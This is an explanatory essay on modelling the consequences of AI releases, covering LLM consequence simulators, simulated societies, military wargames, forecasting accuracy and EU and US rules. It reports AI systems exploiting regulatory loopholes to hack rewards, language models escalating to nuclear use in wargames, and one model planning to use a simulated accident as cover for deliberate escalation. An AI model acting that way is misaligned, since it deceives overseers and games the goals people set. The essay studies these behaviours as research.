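The average win rate is 74% for Vicuna and 70% for GPT-4o-mini, but results vary widely between benchmarks. AdvBench consists mostly of short, openly harmful requests, which a system can refuse without predicting three levels of consequences. WildGuardMix includes harmful requests hidden in long stories, and on this benchmark GPT-4o-mini won 50 comparisons and lost 39, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

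Vicuna is a small open model, and Sun and colleagues used an "uncensored" version trained on examples with the refusals taken out. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger commercial model, wrote the predictions that Vicuna used, so some of the improvement may come from adding a better model. The second column is a fairer test because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the answers and the predictions.

Neither column measures whether the predictions were true. GPT-4o judged the responses, and a false but frightening prediction could still lead to a more cautious response that GPT-4o rated higher. To test how well the simulator forecasts, researchers would need to compare its predicted events with what happened after people followed real advice.

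Of the errors Sun and colleagues found in the predicted sequences, 71.6% were causal inconsistencies, where an event doesn't follow from its supposed cause. The published percentages are consistent with 74 errors, 53 of them causal. But the number of events inspected isn't reported, so the error rate can't be calculated. Seventy-four errors would make the simulator close to useless if 100 events were inspected, but rather good if 5,000 were.

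Another test was based on a real case. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. The prompt described such a plan without naming the company or the year, and the first response explained how to carry it out. After the simulator predicted investigations and public outcry, the revised response advised against the plan.

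This is weak evidence of foresight, because the models' training data almost certainly covered the Volkswagen scandal and the plan is distinctive enough to identify without a name. A fairer test would use events from after the models' training ended and include similar plans that caused no scandal, because a simulator that always predicts outrage would also be correct about Volkswagen.

A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In another case, a user planning to rob a convenience store asked how long to keep his getaway driver waiting. The simulator identified the people the robbery would harm, but the revised response still recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

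All these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models probably make fewer causal errors, but they may also gain less from a simulator. On SafeRLHF, the benefit was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for Vicuna, and Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's better training may have already given it more knowledge of consequences. A replication with the models of late 2026 might or might not find the same benefit, and would be much more informative if it scored the predicted events as well as the answers.

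### Fixing the rules in advance

A simulator can be more consistent if people write its social rules before it runs. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) chose this design in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* because they considered direct judgements of social consequences, by people or language models, too inconsistent. They attribute this inconsistency to long and vague chains of cause and effect. This is plausible, since SaferAI's nine experts disagreed widely even about narrow questions such as how many attacks a criminal group would attempt.

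Liu and colleagues built 72 small simulated societies, 32 of them based on real regulations, to study how AI systems exploit regulatory loopholes. A modeller could use the same design to trace the effects of a release. Each society has a list of possible actions, starting values for a set of variables, rules (some of them probabilistic) for how each action changes those variables, and a formula for the final score. In a simulation of airline ticketing, for example, a traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 for reaching the destination.

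An AI system writes a plan in ordinary language. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then translates it into actions from the list, applies the rules and calculates the score. Human annotators accepted 89.8% of a sample of these translations as reasonable. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether a plan exploited a known loophole, and its judgments matched human labels in 93 of 100 cases. These checks are better than relying on GPT-4o's verdicts alone, but they test only whether the program reads plans correctly, not whether the simulated society behaves like a real one. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of economic damage.

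In the bus example, a modeller could write a rule that the council cancels one evening route for every $50,000 of lost fares. The modeller could then test two pieces of advice under the same rule, and a critic could dispute the $50,000 figure. In the simulator by Sun and colleagues, the council might cancel routes in one run and raise taxes in the next.

But if a fixed rule is wrong, it is wrong in every run. Repeating Dark Winter, for example, would never have shown that its transmission rate for smallpox was probably too high. A fixed simulator also can't produce the hospital's staff shortage unless somebody has written a rule connecting buses to night shifts. To combine the two approaches, a language model could propose many connections, and specialists could discard the bad ones and write rules for the rest.

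### What lies between a model and its users

Both simulators start from a finished response or plan, but several companies may shape a response before anyone reads it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that safety tests should cover the interactions between these companies' products. They call the combined effects a cascade, and distinguish the technical components that interact from the people and firms that control them.

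One example is a chatbot that offers mental health support to a company's employees. One employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's AI service classifies all this as a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan. A language model then writes a therapeutic response based on that plan, and the system files a formal report. A remark about a stressful day has become a high-priority workplace case, even though each component may have worked as its maker intended.

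Testing the components separately could miss this, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 employees each send 50 harmless messages a year. If the outside service sees only those messages and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it makes 50 false reports a year. If the added messages about deadlines raise the rate to 1 in 200, it makes 250. The database contains no errors and the outside service passed its own test, but together they cause 200 extra reports. Interactions can also reduce harm, for example when a filter removes a dangerous answer.

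Neumann and Singh make a conceptual argument without measurements, so it isn't clear how often such cascades cause serious harm. Their point about visibility still matters to developers. The firm that made the language model may never see the database, and the employer may not know how the outside service reached its decision. Publishing the model's weights doesn't help much, because the other components can remain secret. AI agents make the problem harder because they choose tools and services while they work, so the full set of components may not exist until after release.

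A developer could model a few typical deployments instead of the bare model. It could ask vetted customers which databases, filters and services they plan to connect. It can't ask anonymous people who download the weights, so modelling their deployments would be much more speculative.

### Language models as decision-makers

Most consequence models depend on decisions like the council's choice of what to cut in the bus example. In a war game, human players make these decisions. Replacing the players with language models would be far cheaper, but earlier attempts at automation give some reason for caution. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the US military replaced human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased.

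Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran simulations in which one language model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, the model could send messages and choose up to three other actions for each country from a list of 27, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. GPT-3.5 then described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: one with no initial conflict, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

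"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024) had language models act as countries in a 14-day simulation and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant fall in its score over the 14 days. GPT-3.5 had the largest rise in the neutral scenario, from 10.15 to 26.02. Military strength grew in every scenario, even though the countries could choose to disarm.

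| Model, neutral scenario | Average escalation score | Nuclear actions per simulation | Share of all actions that were nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 1.2 | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0 | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 0.4 | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 20.4 | 7.08% |

Even a 0.21% share meant that GPT-3.5 averaged more than one nuclear action per simulation in a scenario that began without a conflict. The average score alone can mislead an analyst about which model is more peaceful. Llama-2-Chat scored less than half as much as GPT-4, but it sometimes used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 took no violent action in this scenario.

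GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, once justified a simulated nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Developers don't normally offer such a model to the public, but the result shows how much a simulated country's behaviour can depend on a stage of training unrelated to foreign policy.

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same game to people and models, whereas Rivera and colleagues had no human players. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The scenario involved an American aircraft carrier group and many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Teams first recommended when to open fire and how to use a new AI-controlled weapon. The weapon then malfunctioned and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games in a typical set-up, with one model simulating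 a whole team.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models weren't closer to people on this measure. A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could have missed some moderate differences.

The discussions were less realistic than the choices. Human players argue, but simulated players mostly made short statements and agreed with each other, even when the instructions stressed that they had to discuss their options. Changing the length of the simulated discussion changed how aggressive the decisions were, but describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference. This insensitivity to character is a serious weakness in a consequence model,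 because the outcome may depend on whether an attacker is cautious or reckless.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

These findings are dated in that nobody would now choose GPT-3.5 to play a president. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 nuclear crisis games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. The two sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder and described in words without numbers. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and informed only that model of the accident.

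| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of appearances with tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games a model played against itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the accident rule raised a lower choice to the top of the escalation ladder. Payne's totals count those two accidents, so the figures for tactical use may also include some unintended escalation.

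GPT-5.2 changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline, counting both sides of the game against itself, and in all eight with a deadline. Different opponents don't explain the change, because its record against Claude alone went from three losses to three wins. But Payne points out that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would settle this.

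The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline shows how both capability evaluations and simulations can mislead a developer. A tester who saw only the games without a deadline might have described the model as too passive. Payne suspects that training with human feedback taught it a restraint that fails under pressure, but acknowledges that outsiders can't prove this.

The models also never chose a concession in roughly 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. Five of the 15 CSIS games with human players ended with a ceasefire and a phased Chinese withdrawal. A consequence model based on Payne's players would leave out one of the main ways the human games ended.

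Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrains people, or that the 80-year record without nuclear war is too short to show how strong human restraint is. Rivera and colleagues had proposed that models learn to escalate because scholars write more about escalation than about de-escalation. The design of Payne's games may also have contributed, since every game had a winner, some briefings included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and one of the two leaders had a reputation for being unpredictable. A person given the same instructions might have been more aggressive than a real president. Without human players in the same games, nobody can separate the models' habits from the effects of the briefing.

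Language models, like human players, can still help find missing steps. One model in Payne's study, for example, produced a plan to use its own accident as cover for a deliberate escalation. A developer using models this way should first check that they make a "cautious" criminal behave differently from a "reckless" one, since the 2024 models failed a similar test.

Estimating probabilities this way is much harder to justify. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 games with GPT-5.2 and found tactical nuclear use in 17% of them, its rate without a deadline. The statistical margin of error would be only about two percentage points either way. But the result might have been close to 100% if the briefing had included a deadline, and running more games without one would not have revealed this.

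## How error grows along a long chain

Running a simulation more times can't correct a wrong input or add a path that nobody modelled. These problems get worse as a chain gets longer, and we can estimate roughly how fast with simple arithmetic.

### Errors in the inputs

Suppose a modeller multiplies nine factors, and each has a 90% chance of lying between a third and three times its best guess. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is then √9, or 3, times as large as the error in a single factor. If the errors all move together, they don't cancel, and the combined error is 9 times as large.

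independent errors: 3^√9 = 27

errors that move together: 3⁹ = 19,683

Even if the errors are independent, the true product could be 27 times higher or lower than the estimate. Real errors are usually partly correlated, and a correlation of only 0.2 between each pair raises the factor from 27 to about 200. Such a correlation can easily arise when one person supplies all the estimates, since an expert who overrates criminals at one step will probably overrate them at the next.

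Multiplying best guesses also understates expected harm, much as Righetti's medians did. If each of the nine factors has a lognormal distribution with its best guess as the median, the expected harm is about seven times the product of those guesses.

Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a step estimated at 50% can be at most twice as likely as the modeller thinks. The largest underestimates therefore tend to come from quantities, which have no such cap. The invented ransomware example from the first section has three quantities: 200 groups, 2 attempts each and $2m of damage per success. If each is independently uncertain by a factor of 3, the baseline of $40m could be anywhere from about $6m to $270m, even if all three step probabilities are right.

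One poorly known input can account for most of the uncertainty, as the guess about a leader's decision did in the model of nuclear false alarms. If three inputs are uncertain by factors of 10, 2 and 2, their product is uncertain by a factor of 12. Knowing the last two inputs exactly would reduce this only to 10, while narrowing the first input's uncertainty from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 would reduce it to 4.4.

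### Steps that depend on one another

Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all attackers could manage each one. About 3% of attackers get through all five if the steps are independent, but 50% do if anyone who passes one step passes them all. A modeller who estimates the share of all attackers who could manage each step gets 0.5 five times in both cases, and multiplying these gives 3% in both. The basic formula requires the chance of passing each step among attackers who passed every earlier one. In the second case those chances are 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their product is the correct 50%.

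Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of passing them all. Attackers who work fast may pass the early steps and then set off an alarm, while careful ones run out of time. If a modeller knows only the average success rate at each of the five steps, the chance of passing them all could be anything from 0 to 50%.

The harm from different attacks can be linked too. Touzet and colleagues describe cyber risks as highly interdependent because an attack can spread across connected systems. In the invented baseline, 20 separate successful attacks cost $40m a year. One attack per decade on a shared supplier, hitting 200 organisations at once, would cost the same on average, but nine years would have no losses and one would have $400m. A regulator who limits the chance of a very bad year would treat the two cases differently.

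### Too many paths, and the missing ones

If events can continue in four ways at each of six steps, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible paths. Some are much more likely than others, but even if a modeller picks a continuation with a 70% chance at every step, the complete path has only a 12% chance of happening. Mistakes also accumulate, so a language-model simulator that gets 5% of its causal links wrong will make at least one error in about 26% of its six-step paths.

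A modeller can shrink the tree by merging paths that lead to the same situation. With four possible situations at each step, 24 points replace the 4,096 paths. This works only if the next event depends on the current situation and not on how it came about. That condition can fail because, for instance, a company that has just recovered from an attack may defend itself better than one that was never attacked.

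Modellers also leave some pathways out. If the included terms are right and don't overlap, the estimated total risk from harmful pathways is a lower bound, because a missing pathway could only add to it. An estimate of marginal risk isn't necessarily a lower bound, because a missing pathway might be a benefit, such as faster repair of software flaws. *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, says that technical tests can't anticipate all the ways people will use a model, and that open release will generally increase both the benefits and the risks.

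A forecasting tournament offers a possible example of missing pathways. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports these medians:

| Question | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% |
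| Expected laboratory escapes killing over 1,000 people by 2050 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Expected biological attacks by states killing over 100,000 people by 2050 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Expected biological attacks by others killing over 100,000 people by 2050 | 0 | 0.038 |

The experts saw more danger overall but less in the specific pathways. Williams suggests that people may not have connected the two kinds of estimate, or that the experts had other pathways in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. If the second explanation is right, adding up the listed pathways would miss much of the risk the experts saw. But the evidence is weak, because there were only 14 biorisk experts and the median can be zero even when a few estimates are large.

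### Why a detailed story seems likely

In one forecast for next year, a cyberattack closes a hospital. In another, criminals use a new AI system to break into a hospital's laundry supplier, steal a password and lock the patient records over a holiday weekend, and the hospital closes. Many people would find the second forecast more believable, but it can't be more likely, because every case of the second is also a case of the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

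People tend to judge how likely a description is by how easily they can picture it and how well its parts fit together. The supplier and the password explain how the hospital could close, which the shorter forecast doesn't. If each of five details has an 80% chance given the ones before it, each seems likely, but the chance that all five are true is only 33%.

The same habit leads people to underrate possibilities that nobody has described. An analyst who writes out one pathway carefully may give it too much probability and leave too little for "some other route".

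When a writer adds a stolen password to the story, the story becomes less likely, because one more thing has to happen. But evidence of a theft, such as police finding the supplier's password for sale, makes a closure more likely.

### When people react to the forecast

Attackers can switch targets, as critics of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment stressed. Defenders can also improve, which SaferAI's models leave out. People can also react to the forecast itself. In the invented example, AI raises the damage to $90m if nobody takes precautions. Suppose that for every $10m of damage a developer forecasts, companies take precautions that prevent $6m. If the developer publishes the $90m figure, the precautions prevent $54m and the actual damage is $36m. The forecast then looks far too high, even though publishing it reduced the damage.

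A forecast F that allows for its own effect must satisfy F = 90 − 0.6F, which gives about $56m. This forecast would come true, but the damage would be $20m higher than if the developer had published $90m. The developer could publish $90m and label it as the damage if nobody reacts, but nobody could then check that figure against the year's losses.

Release can also change the baseline. If a rival responds by releasing its own system sooner, some of the damage done with that system is a consequence of the first developer's decision. A model that compares the world with and without one system would leave out that damage.

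### The record of long forecasts

There is little evidence on how well people forecast over decades. Many old forecasts are too vaguely worded to score, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. An exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023). It scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997 about which countries would become declared nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change.

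The table gives Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear powers: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
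| Nuclear powers: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecaster gives every country the average frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Nuclear specialists beat this forecaster easily over 25 years. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, the specialists' 25-year forecasts scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, on a measure of how reliably they ranked countries that changed status above those that didn't. Border specialists did no better than the other forecasters, and after 25 years both groups were only slightly ahead of the base rate.

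Long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, but the good result that Tetlock and colleagues found rests on only three countries whose nuclear status changed: India, Pakistan and North Korea. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. The effects of releasing an AI system can change much faster, so they will probably be harder to forecast.

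The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. A constant, independent risk of 1% a year becomes a 63% risk over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Most people in the study who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave higher figures for 10 and 25 years, but not as high as a constant underlying risk would imply.

A forecaster can also score well despite judging the risk of a rare disaster poorly. In 1997 nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, compared with 13% for other forecasters. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but one attack would have reversed the ranking.

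Forecasts about AI have done badly over much shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The forecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The forecasters had also overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

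Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individuals didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but there was no good evidence that it beat the rule either. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to people's views about long-term catastrophe, so a developer can't assume that the people with the best three-year records will make the most reliable thirty-year forecasts.

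### Judging the steps or the outcome

SaferAI asked experts about separate steps and multiplied their answers. One critic of this method would rather show specialists the system and ask them to estimate the yearly damage directly. The specialists could then allow for effects that a fixed formula leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals. The critic also doubted that agreement on narrow questions is reassuring. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they disagree with the formula, and a modeller who asks only about the steps won't discover that disagreement.

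SaferAI's researchers replied that their experts found narrow questions easier to answer, and that people asked for a total may each imagine a different scenario. They also want to know which step the risk comes from, which a single total can't show. But they acknowledged that combining the steps might lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. They would like to ask both ways and compare the answers, but have lacked the money and the experts' time.

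Experiments give each side some support. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. For five of those quantities, the table shows the factor by which a typical answer was wrong.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 |
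| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Copies of the magazine TV Guide sold | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting an estimate into parts improved five of the six estimates with answers in the millions or billions, but worsened three of the four with smaller answers. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting when people are very unsure of the total, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts aren't all too high or all too low. Worldwide damage from ransomware probably meets the first condition. A 60% chance of getting into a network is already easy to work with, so splitting it further may do more harm than good. However, the participants were estimating facts from almanacs and had answered an advertisement in a university newspaper.

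*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), which SaferAI's researchers cite, is closer to their case because it tested probabilities. It found that combining conditional judgements gave more accurate and reliable results than asking for the probability directly, apparently because random errors partly cancelled and people gave fewer extreme answers. Combining judgements wouldn't correct an error that they all share, or a formula that leaves out new attackers.

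*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* argues that hardly anyone has tested multiplying step probabilities for yes-or-no events. It quotes a 2006 research review that warned that splitting a question can reduce accuracy when the parts are unfamiliar or when there are so many questions that people get tired. Fatigue is a reasonable concern for SaferAI's experts, who each made 50 estimates.

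It also cites critics who think multiplying the probabilities of each step reliably gives answers that are too low. This could happen if people forget to update the later probabilities on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Eight steps at 70% each give 6%, but if the later steps should average 90% because mostly skilled attackers get that far, the result is several times higher.

Since neither approach has proved clearly better, a developer should ask experts for an overall estimate before showing them the steps, then compare it with the product of the step estimates. If the two differ by a factor of ten, the experts can look for a missing pathway or a dependence between the steps. If the two agree, both could still be wrong, but the formula at least includes everything the experts considered important.

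### Testing the remedies

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see which could change the decision. In the invented case where defenders' AI lowers the third step to 0.15, the marginal risk is $14m a year, below the $25m limit. In the table, one input changes at a time, within an invented range.

| Input | Range | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Third step, with AI | 0.10 to 0.25 | −$4m to +$50m |
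| Criminal groups, with AI | 200 to 300 | +$14m to +$41m |
| Attempts per group, with AI | 2 to 4 | −$4m to +$32m |
| Damage per success, with or without AI | $1m to $4m | +$7m to +$28m |
| Second step, with AI | 0.5 to 0.7 | +$5m to +$23m |

A developer could stop refining the test for the second step and investigate how quickly companies improve their defences. But changing one input at a time doesn't show the effect of changing several together. If attempts rise to 4 and the second step to 0.7, the marginal risk is $44m, more than either change produces alone.

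The modeller finds bounds by setting all inputs to their best values at once, then all to their worst. The marginal risk then lies between −$40m and +$340m. This range is too wide to show whether the system meets a $25m limit, but it would be enough for a $500m limit, because even the worst case would pass. The bounds hold only for the pathways in the model and the ranges the modeller chose.

Comparing ways of releasing the system removes some of the uncertainty. In the first section, immediate open release caused $63m of damage in the first year because defenders needed six months to catch up. If vetted defenders get the system six months before everyone else, the damage is $38m. Three times as many criminal groups would triple both figures, but the head start would still reduce the damage by about 40%.

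That advantage disappears when the developer compares the damage with benefits measured in dollars, because the result then depends on the absolute figures. Suppose public access is worth $30m a year to ordinary users. Open release then has a net cost of $33m, less than the $40m of damage with no release. With three times as many criminal groups, open release has a net cost of $159m and no release costs $120m, so not releasing becomes the better option.

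Robust decision making, which RAND has applied to water planning, is meant for cases where people can't agree on those figures. Analysts run each policy through many possible futures and look for a policy that does acceptably well in most of them, without first deciding which future is most likely. The table shows first-year damage minus benefits to users in three invented futures.

| Future | No release | Open release | Defenders first |
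|---|---|---|---|
| Defences improve after six months | $40m | $33m | $23m |
| Defences don't improve | $40m | $60m | $50m |
| Defences improve, but 100 new groups join once the system is public | $40m | $64.5m | $32m |

Open release costs up to $32.5m more than the best option for a given future, compared with up to $17m for no release and $10m for giving defenders early access. Early access is therefore the most robust of the three by this measure, but it doesn't necessarily have the lowest expected cost. If a developer were sure that defences wouldn't improve, no release would be better.

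The analysts would next look for a future in which their preferred policy fails and try to repair the policy. Here, the developer could promise to make the system public only if tests after six months show that defences have improved. If they haven't, the developer withholds the system and the cost stays at $40m instead of rising to $50m. NTIA lists plans like this, with set times for re-evaluation, among the ways to handle deep uncertainty about AI.

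The repaired policy depends on a reliable test of defences and a list of futures that includes the important ones. If a rival publishes a similar system in the first month, criminals won't have to wait, and withholding the first system will mainly delay the benefits. The developer also has to run the tests before it publishes the weights, because it can't take them back.

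## Release decisions in 2026

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce their models' risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) explains how developers can meet this duty, and it explicitly calls for risk modelling. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter as independent experts appointed by the European Commission.

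### What the EU code asks for

The code covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms linked to the abilities of the most advanced models. Developers that sign it make these promises:

| Stage | What signatories promise |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | To "develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk they identify |
| Modelling | To "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and build on the scenarios |
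| Estimation | To "estimate the probability and severity of harm" |
| Decision | To go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin |
| Report | To send the EU's AI Office the results, the assumptions about use and the reasons for going ahead |

This is close to a full consequence model, but a developer can satisfy the code with much less. The estimate doesn't have to be a number, and the code gives "moderate" and "critical" as acceptable examples. Nobody could later check whether such a forecast was right, as with the simulator that labelled events "medium".

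The code also lets a developer decide on a release without relying on its risk estimate. Signatories sort each risk into tiers, which they must define by what the model can do and may also define by estimates of risk. A developer could therefore write scenarios, call the risk "moderate" and still base its decision on a test score. It would have to explain why its tiers keep the overall risk acceptable, so the modelling has some influence, but the code sets no limit on expected harm.

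The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for release would no longer hold. This may be the most useful thing the code requires of modellers. In the invented ransomware example, a developer could write that release lowers total damage only if defenders reduce the attackers' chance of success at the third step to about 0.11. Others could then watch for evidence that defenders had failed to do so.

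### Who has to follow it, and what has happened so far

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet Article 55 whether or not they sign. Those that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way, and signing isn't conclusive proof of it. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories and adds that an open licence doesn't exempt a model that poses systemic risk.

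The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that the chapter's expert drafters assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But the law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that mark within a few years. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

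The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company €15m or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

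Mondaq reports that the safety requests covered security, tests by outside experts and monitoring after release. The reported topics do not include scenarios or estimates of harm, so the Commission seems to have begun with duties that are easier to check. An official can confirm that outside experts tested a model much more easily than judge whether a developer's probabilities are reasonable.

A European Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar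 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

### The American draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second public draft of its misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1, in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary. That same month, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the documents the guidance relied on.

The draft recommends that a developer write a "threat profile" for each kind of misuse. The profile lists the attackers, the tasks they must complete, the tasks the model would help with and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact, considering how many attackers there may be and what they want. The guidance covers only marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond that of existing tools.

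The EU code applies similar reasoning in one place. Signatories don't have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little.

The American draft goes further than the EU code by suggesting that developers record how their past risk assessments compared with the actual effects of similar models after release. If several developers did this for a few years, they would begin to build the record of forecasts and outcomes that SaferAI and Righetti lacked.

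The draft also recommends a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the limit, with a larger margin when the harm is more severe or less certain. Suppose a developer sets a $25m limit on marginal risk and believes its estimate could be too low by a factor of 3. It would then need an estimate of about $8m or less. The $14m estimate from the invented case with better defences would therefore be too high, even though it is below the $25m limit.

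### Fixed requirements as well as probabilities

The EU code leaves it to developers to propose what counts as acceptable. Touzet and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit those models, and regulators would compare the results with limits they had set in advance. The regulators would then decide whether the developer may deploy the system.

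They would add fixed requirements that apply however unlikely an accident is. An aircraft, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, even if the manufacturer can show that engines hardly ever fail. The US Navy relies even more on such rules for its submarines. It certifies submarines on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as hull measurements, and doesn't accept probabilities.

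Touzet and colleagues found a mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five fields they examined: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. The combination makes sense because the two have different weaknesses. Even if a probability is wrong by a factor of a thousand, as one side's figures must have been in the dispute over altered flu viruses, a fixed requirement still offers some protection. But a fixed requirement covers only the accidents somebody thought to list, so a regulator needs a wider model to look for others.

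They also argue that the probability of some extremely severe harms must be zero, which is too much to require. The take-off rule covers the loss of one engine but doesn't make a crash impossible. A regulator could likewise require a system to withstand particular failures without claiming that this removes all risk.

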